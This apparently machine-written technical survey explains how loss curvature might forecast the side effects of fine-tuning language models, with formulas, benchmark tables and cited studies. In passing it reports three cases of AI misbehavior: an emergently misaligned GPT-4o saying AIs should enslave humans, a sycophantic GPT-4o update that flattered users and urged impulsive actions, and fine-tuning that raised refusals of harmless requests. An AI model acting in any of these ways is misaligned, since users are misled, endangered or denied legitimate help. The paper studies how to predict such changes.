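# Forecasting the Side Effects of Targeted Fine-Tuning from Loss Curvature

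## Side effects of fine-tuning and what it means to forecast them

Fine-tuning is the further training of a trained model on a smaller, chosen set of data. Developers use it to give a general language model a specialty, such as medicine, or to change one behavior, such as how the model responds to dangerous requests. Fine-tuning alters the same internal numbers that the rest of the model's behavior depends on, so it often causes side effects, which are changes the developers didn't intend. Researchers usually find side effects by testing the model afterwards. It is much less settled whether developers could predict them beforehand from the curvature of the starting model's loss, a mathematical property of the model.

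In *Spectral Unforgetting*, Abro and Tahir (2026) measured a severe case. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, a small open-weight language model, on MedQA, a set of multiple-choice medical exam questions. Accuracy on medical questions rose from 63.1% to 75.3%. Before and after fine-tuning, they also tested the model on nine benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) from other fields.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Before (%) | After (%) |
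|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | grade-school math problems | 93.0 | 1.1 |
| Math-500 | harder math problems | 53.2 | 26.4 |
| TriviaQA | trivia | 47.7 | 36.7 |
| IFEval | following exact instructions | 34.6 | 30.3 |
| MNLI | whether one sentence follows from another | 84.6 | 82.7 |
| ARC-Challenge | science questions | 86.4 | 91.4 |
| TruthfulQA | resisting common falsehoods | 65.5 | 75.5 |
| MMLU | knowledge across 57 subjects | 60.4 | 75.5 |
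| HellaSwag | choosing a sensible continuation | 50.6 | 87.8 |

The mean of the nine scores fell from 64.0% to 56.4%, but this average doesn't show that the grade-school math score dropped almost to zero while several others rose.

Abro and Tahir repeated the procedure with seven training tasks on each of two models, the second being Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. In 13 of the 14 model-task pairs, they found a "collapse" on at least one benchmark, a strong word for what they define as any drop of three percentage points or more. Of the 30 drops, 19 were between three and ten points and only four were larger than twenty. Of the remaining 96 results, 55 improved by at least three points and 41 stayed about level. They trained each pair only once, so any single number might change in a repeat with different random choices.

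Medical data alone does not explain the lost math. When Abro and Tahir trained the same model on the same questions with LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices, GSM8K accuracy stayed at 90.2% and medical accuracy still reached 73.2%. Llama, trained on the medical questions with ordinary fine-tuning, lost at most 3.6 points on any benchmark. When they averaged Qwen's old and new weights equally, GSM8K accuracy recovered to 85.9% with no loss of medical accuracy, which suggests that the full update had made the skill inaccessible without erasing it. Fine-tuning also changed safety behavior, though none of the tasks concerned safety. Training on Winogrande, a set of pronoun puzzles, cut the share of harmful requests that Qwen refused from 96% to 81%. Training on WikiQA, a task of picking correct answers to factual questions, raised the share of harmless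 requests it refused from 2.8% to 15.6%.

Other training pipelines do far less harm. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert et al., 2025) compared almost 30 combinations of model and training method and found mostly low to moderate losses in the widely used ones. In the experiments reported in *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* (2026), all eight models matched or beat their starting averages on general tests in German after more training on clinical text and a final step of weight merging, though averages can hide a loss on one test behind a gain on another. To be useful, a forecast therefore has to distinguish harmless runs from severely damaging ones.

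### Weights, loss and curvature

A language model consists of a long list of numbers, called its weights, and a fixed arithmetic procedure that uses them to turn a text into a probability for every possible next word. The loss is a number that measures how badly the model predicts a given set of data. It is low when the model gives the actual text high probability. The gradient lists, for every weight, how the loss would change if that weight grew slightly. Training repeatedly computes the gradient and adjusts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Fine-tuning does the same with new data, starting from the weights that earlier training produced. The update, written Δ, is the weights after fine-tuning minus the weights before it.

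Fine-tuning optimizes only the loss on the new data. Measuring a side effect requires a second loss, the reference loss, which is the average loss on data chosen to represent a behavior that should not change. This data might be worked problems for math, and harmful requests with refusals as the correct answers for safety.

We can picture the reference loss as the height of a landscape, with the weights as a position on the map. A model that has learned a behavior well sits near the bottom of a valley, which might be a long gorge with steep walls to the east and west and an almost level floor running north and south. At the bottom the ground is flat in every direction, so the gradient can't be used to tell which directions are dangerous. The curvature can, because it measures how quickly the slope builds up as one walks away. If the curvature is a hundred times greater toward the east than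 toward the north, a short step east raises the loss a hundred times as much as an equal step north. A real model has billions of directions where the map has two, and each behavior has its own landscape over the same map. The same step can therefore barely change the loss on trivia but sharply raise the loss on arithmetic.

That is the intuition behind the quadratic forecast, which estimates the rise in a reference loss from the update and the curvature along it. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) relates the damage from a small update to how far the weights move and how sharply the loss curves in that direction. A forecast made from curvature alone assumes that the model starts at a minimum of the reference loss, so it can predict harm or no change but never improvement. Improvements outnumbered declines in Abro and Tahir's results, however, so the starting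 model was evidently not at a minimum for the benchmarks that improved.

### Several names for unintended change

Researchers in different fields have encountered side effects separately and given them different names. In continual learning, which studies models that learn one task after another, the term is forgetting, meaning a rise in loss or a fall in accuracy on earlier tasks after training on a new one. *MixSD* (2026), a paper on teaching language models new facts, defines forgetting as the rise in reference loss. Harmon and colleagues instead count the questions that a model answered correctly before training and wrongly after, arguing that remembering one US president does not make up for forgetting another. Their count needs a correction for chance, because two models guessing at random on yes-or-no questions would appear to show 25% forgetting.

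The term "locality" comes from model editing, in which researchers try to change a single stored fact, such as who holds an office. Locality is the degree to which answers outside the scope of the edit stay the same, so high locality means few side effects.

The alignment tax is the capability a model loses through training meant to make it safer or better aligned. Harmon and colleagues treat it as a kind of forgetting that follows reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgments of a model's answers guide its training.

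Emergent misalignment is broad misbehavior that appears after a model is fine-tuned on flawed data for a narrow task. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security holes. When asked ordinary questions unrelated to code, the resulting model sometimes said that AIs should enslave humans.

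All these terms refer to unintended change, but the change is measured on different data: earlier tasks, unrelated facts, tests of ability, or open-ended questions. The choice of data matters a great deal to a curvature forecast because each dataset has its own reference loss, and therefore its own valley. A forecast that works for arithmetic may not predict changes in a model's attitude toward human freedom at all.

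### Forecast, estimate and constraint

Curvature can enter at three moments, and published results for one of them easily pass for results about another.

A forecast is made before training, using only the starting model and the planned training data. Because no weight update exists yet, forecasting requires predicting the update as well as measuring the curvature. An estimate made after training only has to combine the curvature with the actual update. During training, curvature can be used to limit how far the weights move in steep directions. *Parameter Importance is Not Static* (2026) describes a family of such methods, which identify the weights with high curvature at the start and protect them from change throughout training.

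If curvature gives a poor estimate of the damage even with the true update, it is unlikely to do better with a guessed one. A good after-the-fact estimate is only partial evidence that forecasting will work, because a forecast must also predict the update. Success with a curvature-based constraint is weaker evidence still. A penalty on movement can reduce forgetting simply by keeping the weights closer to where they began, even when the curvature doesn't identify the directions that matter.

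Some methods fall between a forecast and an estimate because they begin the training and extrapolate from early results. Kwapong (2026), in *Does Learning Order Explain Forgetting?*, measures warning signals during roughly the first 5% of training on a new task, in small image-recognition networks. *TuneAhead* (2026) uses a short probe run on the planned data and records, among other things, how far accuracy drops on an unrelated test. A developer who gets an early warning can still stop, but only after doing part of a run.

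### What would count as success

At minimum, a forecast should rank behaviors correctly from most to least damaged. For Qwen's medical training, the correct order would be grade-school math, harder math, then trivia. Researchers score a ranking with a rank correlation, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no relation. Kwapong used this score to test the penalty from elastic weight consolidation on networks that had learned the old task well. This standard method multiplies each weight's squared movement by an estimate of the weight's importance. On three sets of images, the penalty's rank correlation with the eventual damage was between 0.33 and 0.58 where forgetting was slow and between 0.59 and 0.84 where it was fast. Another signal built from curvature did better in the slow cases (0.70 to 0.81) and worse or no better in the fast ones. No single figure therefore describes how well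 curvature ranks damage under all conditions.

Kwapong ranked training runs by the damage each did to one earlier task. A developer with one planned run instead needs to rank many behaviors by the damage that run will do to each, and success at the first kind of ranking does not guarantee success at the second.

A forecast can rank side effects correctly and still get their sizes badly wrong, as Kwapong points out. If a forecast had named math as the skill most likely to suffer from the medical training but predicted a drop of only five points, a developer might reasonably have gone ahead. The quadratic forecast also predicts how much the loss will rise, whereas developers mostly care about accuracy or behavior. Translating the predicted rise into a change in either one is a further step that can fail.

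Finally, a forecast has to outperform methods that need less computation. The obvious one is to measure how far the weights moved, on the theory that bigger changes do more harm. *MixSD* compares this distance with a measure of how strongly the update pointed along high-curvature directions, regardless of its length. The comparison covers about 40 checkpoints (saved states of a model during training) for each of three sizes of Qwen3 model. Distance correlated only weakly with forgetting, at 0.34, 0.02 and 0.10 from the smallest model to the largest, while the direction measure correlated more strongly, at 0.56, 0.82 and 0.57. But a correlation of 0.56 leaves about two thirds of the variation unexplained. The measure also requires the finished update, so the result supports estimating forgetting after training and only indirectly supports forecasting it.

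Within a single run, distance cannot be used to predict whether math or trivia will suffer more, because it is one number for the whole model. The main alternative to a curvature forecast there is a probe run, in which one trains briefly, tests, and extrapolates. *TuneAhead* reports that early forgetting is "surprisingly predictive" of later drift. To improve on a probe run, a curvature forecast would have to be more accurate, take less compute, or cover behaviors for which nobody has a test.

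### Why a developer would want one

Testing for side effects is expensive, and it happens after the developer has already paid for training. Abro and Tahir needed 126 benchmark scores to check 14 fine-tuned models for nine abilities, and users of a commercial model rely on far more than nine. A developer who could forecast the likely damage could change the data, or switch to a gentler method such as LoRA, before paying for the run.

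Developers also test only for the problems they have in mind. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model markedly more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing the update three days later, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Its staff had discussed the risk for some time, but the company admitted it had no deployment evaluations tracking sycophancy, according to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*. Later, starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models mentioned goblins and gremlins more and more often in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* traces the habit partly to training for an optional "Nerdy" personality, which had unintentionally rewarded such metaphors, and notes that no drop in test scores had revealed it. The personality accounted for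 2.5% of responses and 66.7% of goblin mentions, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, and the habit spread to other modes during training.

Safety researchers have explicitly asked for ways to predict the side effects of fine-tuning. Betley and colleagues write that emergent misalignment surprised even people in the field, and they call for frameworks to help anticipate such problems "before they happen". In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) study how harmless fine-tuning weakens a model's safety training. They hope for a move from "reactive red-teaming" (attacking a model to find its faults) to "predictive diagnostics".

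Curvature forecasts could only partly fulfill that wish, because they need a reference loss computed on data that represent the behavior in question. A developer who had never thought of goblins would have had no goblin data. If forecasts took little enough compute, a developer could realistically hope to run them over a large and varied sample of ordinary conversations, then closely read the ones where the planned training seemed most likely to change the model's answers.

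## The quadratic forecast and its premises

The quadratic forecast applies Taylor's theorem, which approximates a function near a point using its derivatives at that point. Fine-tuning moves the weights from their starting values θ to θ + Δ, so its side effect on a reference loss L is L(θ + Δ) − L(θ).

### Slope and curvature along the update

The model has billions of weights, but we can reduce the problem to one variable by following the straight line from θ to θ + Δ. Let t run from 0 at the start of the line to 1 at its end, and let φ(t) be the reference loss at θ + tΔ. Training takes a less direct path, but the final loss depends only on the final weights. That loss, φ(1), is approximately φ(0) + φ′(0) + ½φ″(0), which is the starting loss, plus the initial slope, plus half the initial rate at which the slope changes.

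The slope φ′(0) equals gᵀΔ, where g is the gradient of the reference loss. To compute it, one multiplies each weight's gradient by that weight's change and adds up the products. The second derivative φ″(0) equals ΔᵀHΔ. Here H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives with one entry for every pair of weights, and one multiplies each entry by the changes in its two weights and again adds everything up. Together these give

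L(θ + Δ) − L(θ) ≈ gᵀΔ + ½ΔᵀHΔ.

*Why Zeroth-Order Adaptation May Forget Less* (Shu, Mu and Dai, 2026) gives the error in the quadratic forecast, which grows with the cube of the update's length if the Hessian changes smoothly near the starting weights. Halving an update therefore halves the gradient term, cuts the curvature term to a quarter, and cuts the error to roughly an eighth.

If the model starts at a minimum of the reference loss, the gradient is zero and only ½ΔᵀHΔ remains. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* splits that term into two factors by defining the directional curvature κ as ΔᵀHΔ divided by the squared length of the update, ‖Δ‖². The forecast becomes

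½ × ‖Δ‖² × κ.

The squared length measures how far the weights moved, and κ depends only on the direction of the move. Doubling an update's length quadruples the forecast damage, but changing its direction can alter the forecast far more.

Using this formula doesn't require writing out the full Hessian H, which would have 10¹⁸ entries for a model with a billion weights. In *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, Granziol and Juarev (2026) compute the product of H with any chosen direction. They move the weights slightly forward and slightly back along that direction, compute the gradient at both points, and divide the difference between the gradients by the distance between the points. This takes about as much computation as computing two gradients.

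### A version for output probabilities

Often a developer has no set of correct answers and wants the model to keep answering as it does now. The natural measure is then the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's output probabilities before and after the update. This is the average, over outputs sampled from the starting model, of the logarithm of the ratio of each output's old probability to its new one. It is zero if the probabilities are the same and positive otherwise.

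This has a convenient consequence. The divergence is zero when Δ is zero and can't be negative anywhere, so the starting weights are always at its minimum and there is no gradient term to worry about. Pang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Where to Adapt Matters*, give a short proof that also yields the second-order term. Probabilities add up to one whatever the weights are, so every derivative of their sum is zero. Differentiating once shows that the gradient of the log-probability averages to zero over the model's own outputs. Differentiating twice shows that the second derivative of the log-probability averages to −F, where the Fisher matrix F is the average of that gradient multiplied by itself, entry by entry. The divergence is built from the log-probability with a minus sign, so its matrix of second derivatives is F, and

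KL ≈ ½ΔᵀFΔ.

The proof requires that the output probabilities vary smoothly with the weights and that none of them switches between zero and nonzero. A language model normally meets the second condition because it gives every possible next word a nonzero probability.

This divergence is itself a reference loss in which the starting model's own answers count as correct, so any change counts as a worsening. When Qwen's HellaSwag score jumped after medical training, the divergence must have risen too, and a forecast made with F could not have shown that the change was an improvement. The formula can at least be tested, and *How Far Does Second-Order Linear Response Predict Quantization Mismatch?* (Lu and Ni, 2026) uses it to predict the effect of quantization (rounding the weights to save memory) on five language models.

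### Two weights, two behaviors

A model with two weights can show what the curvature adds to the distance. Suppose behavior A has a curvature of 100 along the first weight and 1 along the second, behavior B has 1 and 100, and the weights don't interact. The starting model is at a minimum for both behaviors. Fine-tuning changes the first weight by 0.01 and the second by 0.1.

The forecast for A is ½(100 × 0.0001 + 1 × 0.01), or 0.01. The forecast for B is ½(1 × 0.0001 + 100 × 0.01), or about 0.5. If the loss is the usual one for language models, a rise of 0.01 means that the probability the model assigns to the right next word falls by about 1%, on a geometric average, and a rise of 0.5 means that it falls by about 39%.

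| | Behavior A | Behavior B |
|---|---|---|
| Curvature along the two weights | 100 and 1 | 1 and 100 |
| Squared length of the update | 0.0101 | 0.0101 |
| Directional curvature | 2.0 | 99.0 |
| Quadratic forecast | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| Bound from the largest eigenvalue | 0.505 | 0.505 |

The last row is an older and cruder use of curvature. The eigenvectors of a Hessian are perpendicular directions that do not interact, and the eigenvalue of each is the curvature along it. In the example, these directions are the two weights. No direction curves more sharply than the one with the largest eigenvalue, so the quadratic term cannot exceed half that eigenvalue times the squared length of the update. *Understanding the Role of Training Regimes in Continual Learning* (Mirzadeh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2020) used this bound to explain why a small network forgets less when trained in some ways than in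 others. On a sequence of scrambled-digit tasks, the network forgot about twelve times as much of the first task when trained with settings that favor narrow valleys as with settings that favor wide ones. Across many such settings, the bound correlated well with forgetting.

Within one network, however, the bound is the same for A and B (0.505), although one is damaged fifty times as much as the other. Even when behaviors differ in their largest eigenvalue, the bound ranks them in the same order for every update, so a developer would get the same list of at-risk behaviors whether the planned training concerned medicine or poetry.

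### Why a few directions matter so much

Mirzadeh and colleagues knew that their bound was loose. They reasoned that an update learned on a second task is more or less random with respect to the steep directions of the first. In a very high-dimensional space, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any one eigenvector, so the spectrum (the full set of eigenvalues) should matter more than the largest eigenvalue.

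Arjevani (2026), in *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning*, describes a persistent pattern in trained networks in which most Hessian eigenvalues are close to zero and a few isolated ones are much larger. For a ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, *Hessian Surgery* (2026) reports eight large eigenvalues ranging from 828.6 down to 20.5, and a median of 0.0134 for those near zero. Granziol and Juarev also find isolated large eigenvalues in Pythia-160M, a small language model.

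The directional curvature is an average of the eigenvalues, each weighted by the share of the update's squared length that lies along its eigenvector. If an update to the ResNet-50 had 1% of its squared length along the steepest direction and the other 99% along directions of median curvature, the 1% would contribute more than 600 times as much to the forecast damage as the rest. A forecaster therefore mostly needs to know how much of an update lies along the few steepest directions.

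If updates were random relative to the old task's loss curvature, almost none of a new-task update would lie in the old task's steepest directions. Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *On the Implicit Adversariality of Catastrophic Forgetting in Deep Continual Learning* and found that it failed. In their networks, nearly 10% of the new-task update lay in the steepest 0.06% of directions, over 150 times the share expected by chance. This happened even when the old task was classifying images and the new one was judging the sentiment of sentences.

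Peng and colleagues express the forecast as half the product of the squared distance, the average curvature over all directions, and an alignment factor, which averages 1 for random updates. In the two-weight example, the average curvature is 50.5 for both behaviors, and the alignment is 0.04 for A and 1.96 for B. In their experiments, the alignment reached the order of a thousand, and random changes of the weights did almost no harm. They attribute the high alignment to training on the old task, which leaves weight matrices that pass signals mainly along a few directions. These matrices shape both the old task's curvature and the new task's gradients, so the new task's updates tend to follow directions in which the old task's loss curves sharply. They prove this only for simplified networks without nonlinear steps. The damage has a pattern that someone might learn to predict, but a forecast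 that assumed a random direction for the unknown update could be too low by a factor of a thousand.

### When the gradient term matters

Most of this literature drops gᵀΔ on the grounds that long training has driven the gradient close to zero. This is reasonable for the training loss averaged over all the training data, but not for the loss on a single behavior. As *Activation Sensitivity as a Unifying Principle for Post-Training Quantization* (2026) points out, the average gradient of a converged model is small because the gradients from different tokens (words or pieces of words) cancel, though many of them are individually large. A reference loss for arithmetic or refusals averages over a small and unusual selection of text, and there is no reason to expect the gradients to cancel there too. *VisionMX* (2026), which uses the same expansion, also cautions that pretraining doesn't guarantee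 a zero gradient even on the pretraining loss itself.

A small gradient can change the sign of a forecast. Suppose that in the two-weight example the loss for behavior A has a gradient of −0.5 along the second weight. The gradient term is then −0.05, which outweighs the curvature term of 0.01, so the forecast for A becomes a 0.04 decrease in loss. Fine-tuning that continues in the same direction can later harm the behavior it first helped. An update ten times as long multiplies the gradient term by ten and the curvature term by a hundred, and the forecast becomes a 0.5 increase in loss.

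Some direct evidence suggests that large language models are not at a minimum of the loss on ordinary text. Granziol and Juarev estimated the spectrum of OpenAI's 120-billion-parameter open model on Wikipedia articles and found very large negative eigenvalues. These cannot occur at a minimum, because negative curvature means that the loss decreases in some direction. They call the result only indicative, because OpenAI has not published how it trained the model.

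The gradient's share of the damage depends on how well the model has learned the behavior. Kwapong measured the gradient and curvature terms after 20 steps of training on a new task. For networks that had reached an average accuracy of at least 97% on the old tasks, the gradient term made up 25% to 35% of the combined size of the two terms where forgetting was slow, and 10% to 12% where it was fast. Despite its larger share in the slow cases, the gradient term was no use for ranking the damage there, while the curvature term ranked it well (rank correlations of 0.71 to 0.87). In a small image network that had stalled at 78% accuracy, the gradient term's share was 57% where forgetting was slow, and it ranked the damage better than the curvature term did (rank correlations of 0.43 and 0.17). Language models also have many half-learned abilities, such as Qwen's ability to follow exact instructions.

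The length of the update matters too. In *Identifying Sensitive Weights via Post-quantization Integral*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2025) rounded the weights of Llama 3.2 1B to four bits and measured the loss at several points between the original and rounded weights.

| Fraction of the full change | Rise predicted from the gradient (millionths) | Actual rise (millionths) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.89 | 0.95 |
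| 1% | 8.9 | 18.1 |
| 10% | 89 | 1,000 |
| 100% | 892 | 100,000 |

The gradient accounts for nearly all of the rise at the smallest step, but only about 1% of it at the full change. From the second row down, the remainder grows about a hundredfold each time the step grows tenfold, as a quadratic term would. Hu and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the second-order expansion fails at full distance, because their estimate of the curvature term was far too small. Their results don't show whether the expansion or the estimate was at fault.

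Each fine-tuning step moves the weights against the gradient of the loss on the new data, whereas rounding errors don't depend on the loss. If the reference loss has a similar gradient, the same step also improves the reference behavior. This is one plausible source of the many improvements Abro and Tahir saw. Dropping the gradient term also saves very little computation, since computing g takes one ordinary pass over the reference data, though g has to be the gradient at the weights where fine-tuning starts. *First-Order Error Matters* (2025) reports that once quantization has shifted some of Llama3-8B's weights, the gradient term is no longer safe to ignore, and the same may be true after several rounds of fine-tuning.

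### Six premises

A curvature forecast of side effects therefore depends on six premises, and it can fail if any of them is false. An estimate made after training doesn't need the fifth premise, because the update can then be measured.

1. The reference loss stands for the behavior. When the loss on the chosen data rises, the behavior has to get worse, and when the loss stays level, the behavior has to stay as it was.

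2. The gradient term is negligible, or the forecast includes it. Otherwise the forecast misses improvements and can get the sign of a small change wrong.

3. The estimate of the matrix is good. The full Hessian is too large to store, so practical methods approximate it or put the Gauss-Newton or Fisher matrix in its place. Whatever they use has to preserve the curvature along the update.

4. The update stays where the quadratic holds. Far enough from the starting weights, the curvature measured there no longer describes the landscape.

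5. The developer can predict the update before training. It is not enough to predict its length. If someone had guessed (0.1, 0.01) in the two-weight example instead of (0.01, 0.1), the distance would have been exactly right, and the forecast would have named A as the behavior in danger when it was B.

6. The developer knows which behaviors are at risk, or at least has reference data that cover them.

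## The Hessian, Gauss-Newton and Fisher matrices

The third premise requires a good estimate of the matrix in the quadratic forecast. Researchers use the Hessian H, the Gauss-Newton matrix G or the Fisher matrix F. For a language model, G and F are the same. All three are too large to store, so the quality of the approximation can matter more than which matrix is chosen.

### Three definitions and a remainder

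Splitting the loss into two steps makes the definitions easier to follow. Given an input x (for a language model, the text so far), the network first computes a list of scores z, one for each possible next word. The loss ℓ then compares these scores with the correct answer y. Let J be the table of first derivatives of the scores, with a row for each score and a column for each weight. Let H_out be the Hessian of ℓ with respect to the scores instead of the weights.

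| Matrix | Average over the reference data of | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| H | the second derivatives of ℓ for every pair of weights | how fast the slope of the reference loss changes |
| G | JᵀH_outJ | the same, if the scores were linear in the weights |
| F | ssᵀ, where s is the gradient of the log-probability of an answer sampled from the model | how much a small weight change alters the output probabilities |

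The chain rule connects H and G. As Martens (2014), in *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method*, sets out,

H = G + R,

where the remainder R is built from each score's own Hessian, multiplied by the derivative of the loss with respect to that score. With the usual loss for language models, this derivative is the model's error on the word: the probability it gave the word, minus 1 if the word was correct. R is therefore zero if the scores are linear in the weights or if the model makes no errors. Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019), in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*, prove that the gap between H and G shrinks as the errors do. *Stochastic and Noisy Oracles in Smooth Continuous Optimization* (2026) proves a similar bound for squared-error losses and points out that G has no setting one could adjust to make it more accurate.

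G can miss a rise in loss even in a model with two weights. Suppose the model's output is w₁w₂, both weights are 1, and the loss is half the squared difference between the output and a target. The update (0.1, −0.1) changes the output from 1 to 0.99. If the target is 1, the loss hardly changes, and G correctly forecasts no rise. If the target is 3, the loss rises by 0.02, but G still forecasts no rise and the gradient term is again zero. H forecasts this rise correctly because it includes the remainder.

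A language model can't predict text perfectly, but its errors average to zero for each input if the answers in the data occur as often as its probabilities imply. The remainder R then averages to zero too. R therefore matters most where the model's predictions are consistently wrong, as they are for a half-learned skill or for reference answers in an unfamiliar style.

Martens also argues that R disappears in networks built from ReLUs, units that output either zero or their input unchanged, but this holds only for pairs of weights in the same layer. Weights in successive layers multiply each other, as w₁ and w₂ do above, and a product of two weights has curvature even when every unit is linear.

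But G has the advantage that it never has negative curvature. H can, and Granziol and Juarev found very negative eigenvalues of H in OpenAI's open model. Martens suspects that negative curvature is less trustworthy than positive curvature over long distances, since the loss can't keep falling forever. Because no example contributes negative curvature to G, examples can't cancel each other out, and a small sample gives a steadier estimate of G than of H.

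### Why Gauss-Newton and Fisher coincide

Language models turn scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates each score and divides by the total. The cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the correct word's probability, or

ℓ = −z_y + log Σ exp(z_c),

where the sum runs over all possible words c. The correct answer y appears only in the first term, which is linear, so it drops out when one differentiates twice. What remains is H_out = diag(π) − ππᵀ, where π is the list of probabilities and diag(π) has them on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

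The Fisher matrix F is the average outer product of the gradient of a sampled word's log-probability with itself. This gradient is Jᵀ(e − π), where e is a list with a 1 for the sampled word and 0 for all others. The average of (e − π)(e − π)ᵀ over words drawn with probabilities π is diag(π) − ππᵀ, which is H_out again. G and F are therefore equal, since both are the average of JᵀH_outJ over the data.

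To first order, an update Δ changes the scores by JΔ, and ΔᵀGΔ is the variance of those changes under the model's own probabilities. Raising every score equally has no effect, because the probabilities stay the same. For a choice between two words with probabilities p and 1 − p, the variance is proportional to p(1 − p), so a word with probability near 1 adds little curvature. *Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity through the Lens of Fisher* (2026) shows that, if the model generated the responses, the diagonal of F for a whole response splits into contributions from its individual tokens.

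Since y has dropped out, G and F don't depend on which answer is correct. If a reference set contained harmful requests with the one-word answer "No", changing every answer to "Yes" would leave both matrices unchanged. In longer answers, the early words matter only because they are part of the input for the later ones.

### A valid measure away from a minimum

Models rarely start at a minimum of the reference loss, so ½ΔᵀGΔ isn't a complete expansion of that loss. It is, however, the exact second-order expansion of a different quantity. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, use the Bregman divergence, which is the loss minus its tangent at the starting scores z₀:

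D = ℓ(z, y) − ℓ(z₀, y) − ∇ℓ(z₀, y)ᵀ(z − z₀).

The cross-entropy loss is a convex function of the scores, meaning that it never falls below its tangent. D therefore has its minimum at the starting weights, as the KL divergence does, and its gradient is zero there. The remainder R is also zero there, because it multiplies each score's Hessian by the derivative of D with respect to that score, which is zero at z₀. The Hessian of D at the starting weights is therefore just G.

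For cross-entropy, the correct answer cancels out of D as well, which is then exactly the KL divergence between the model's old and new probabilities. *CrispEdit* (Ikram, Firouzkouhi et al., 2026), a method for editing facts in language models, also uses the Bregman divergence, because developers seldom train large models to convergence.

D omits the tangent, which is the part of the loss that shows whether the scores moved toward the right answers. Adding the gradient term gᵀΔ restores most of this information and leaves out only the contribution of R.

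Bae and colleagues' results illustrate how far the two quantities can differ. They study influence functions, which use curvature to estimate how a trained model would change if one training example were missing. On five small image networks, the estimates had correlations of 0.81 to 0.99 with the result of optimizing an objective built from D and a penalty on distance, but −0.28 to 0.51 with the result of continuing to train without the example.

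### The true Fisher and the empirical Fisher

The definition of F requires answers sampled from the model. Many researchers use the answers in the dataset instead and call the result the empirical Fisher. Kunstner and colleagues stress that, despite the name, this is not an empirical estimate of F, because the answers don't come from the model's distribution.

The effect is easy to compute for a choice between two answers. Each example contributes the same direction to both matrices, but with a different multiplier in each.

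| Probability given to the correct answer | Multiplier in the true Fisher | Multiplier in the empirical Fisher |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.0001 |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.81 |

The empirical Fisher understates the curvature of a well-learned behavior by a factor of about 100 and overstates that of a failing one by a factor of 9. It can also reverse the order of sensitivity. Answers with probability 0.50 are more sensitive than answers with probability 0.10 under the true Fisher, but less sensitive under the empirical Fisher.

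Kunstner and colleagues dispute the common defense that the two matrices agree near a minimum, because this requires a model able to match the true distribution of answers and enough data to identify it. In a simple classification problem where the model's assumptions were false, the empirical Fisher was badly wrong even at the minimum and with plenty of data. The models in those tests were over 85% accurate, so good performance did not guarantee a good matrix. When a large network fits its training data almost perfectly, each example's gradient is close to zero, so the empirical Fisher nearly vanishes while the Hessian does not.

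*Affect and Effect* (2026), which studies models that recognize emotions from brain recordings, reports a more encouraging result. The empirical Fisher approached the true Fisher as the sample grew, but needed at least about 500 examples. However, more data help only when the model's probabilities are roughly right. When they are not, even the true Fisher can be a poor approximation of the Hessian, according to the same paper.

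Van de Ven (2025), in *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, tested how much the choice matters in practice. He compared five ways of computing the diagonal of F, which elastic weight consolidation uses in its penalty, on Split CIFAR-10. In this benchmark, a network learns to tell apart the two image classes in each of five pairs, one pair after another.

| How he computed the diagonal | Final accuracy (%) | Training time (seconds) |
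|---|---|---|
| Exactly, averaging over every class | 84.9 | 972 |
| Exactly, on only 500 examples per task | 84.6 | 668 |
| One label sampled from the model | 83.8 | 817 |
| Empirical Fisher | 83.3 | 817 |
| Empirical Fisher, with gradients summed over batches before squaring | 83.4 | 667 |
| No penalty | 69.5 | 627 |

Van de Ven recommends computing the Fisher exactly on fewer examples rather than using a cruder method on more. However, the exact version is only 1.6 points more accurate than the empirical Fisher, about 1.6 times the standard error if one treats the 30 runs of each method as independent.

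Another of his results is more worrying for forecasting. On an easier set of digit tasks, all five methods reached about 99%, but the batched version needed a penalty orders of magnitude stronger than the exact one because gradients within a batch partly cancel before they are squared. Two popular continual learning libraries use the batched version. Someone who uses the matrix as a penalty can tune the strength until it works without noticing that the scale is wrong. A forecast has no strength to tune, so the same error would make the predicted damage wrong by orders of magnitude.

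Averaging over every class is impractical for a language model, whose vocabulary often exceeds 100,000 tokens. But sampling one answer from the model gives an unbiased estimate of F. Kunstner and colleagues note that this takes no more computation than the empirical Fisher.

### Fitting the matrix into memory

The table shows how many numbers each method has to store for a model with 200 weight matrices, each 4,096 × 4,096, or 3.4 billion weights in total.

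| Method | What it keeps | Numbers stored |
|---|---|---|
| Full matrix | every pair of weights | 1.1 × 10¹⁹ |
| Block-diagonal | every pair within the same weight matrix | 5.6 × 10¹⁶ |
| Diagonal | each weight's own curvature | 3.4 × 10⁹ |
| K-FAC | two small matrices per layer | 6.7 × 10⁹ |
| EK-FAC | the same, plus a corrected curvature for each direction | 1.0 × 10¹⁰ |
| Top 100 eigenvectors | the steepest directions | 3.4 × 10¹¹ |
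| Random projection | 10,000 numbers for each of 1,000 examples | 1.0 × 10⁷ |
| Hessian-vector product | the update and one result | 6.7 × 10⁹ |

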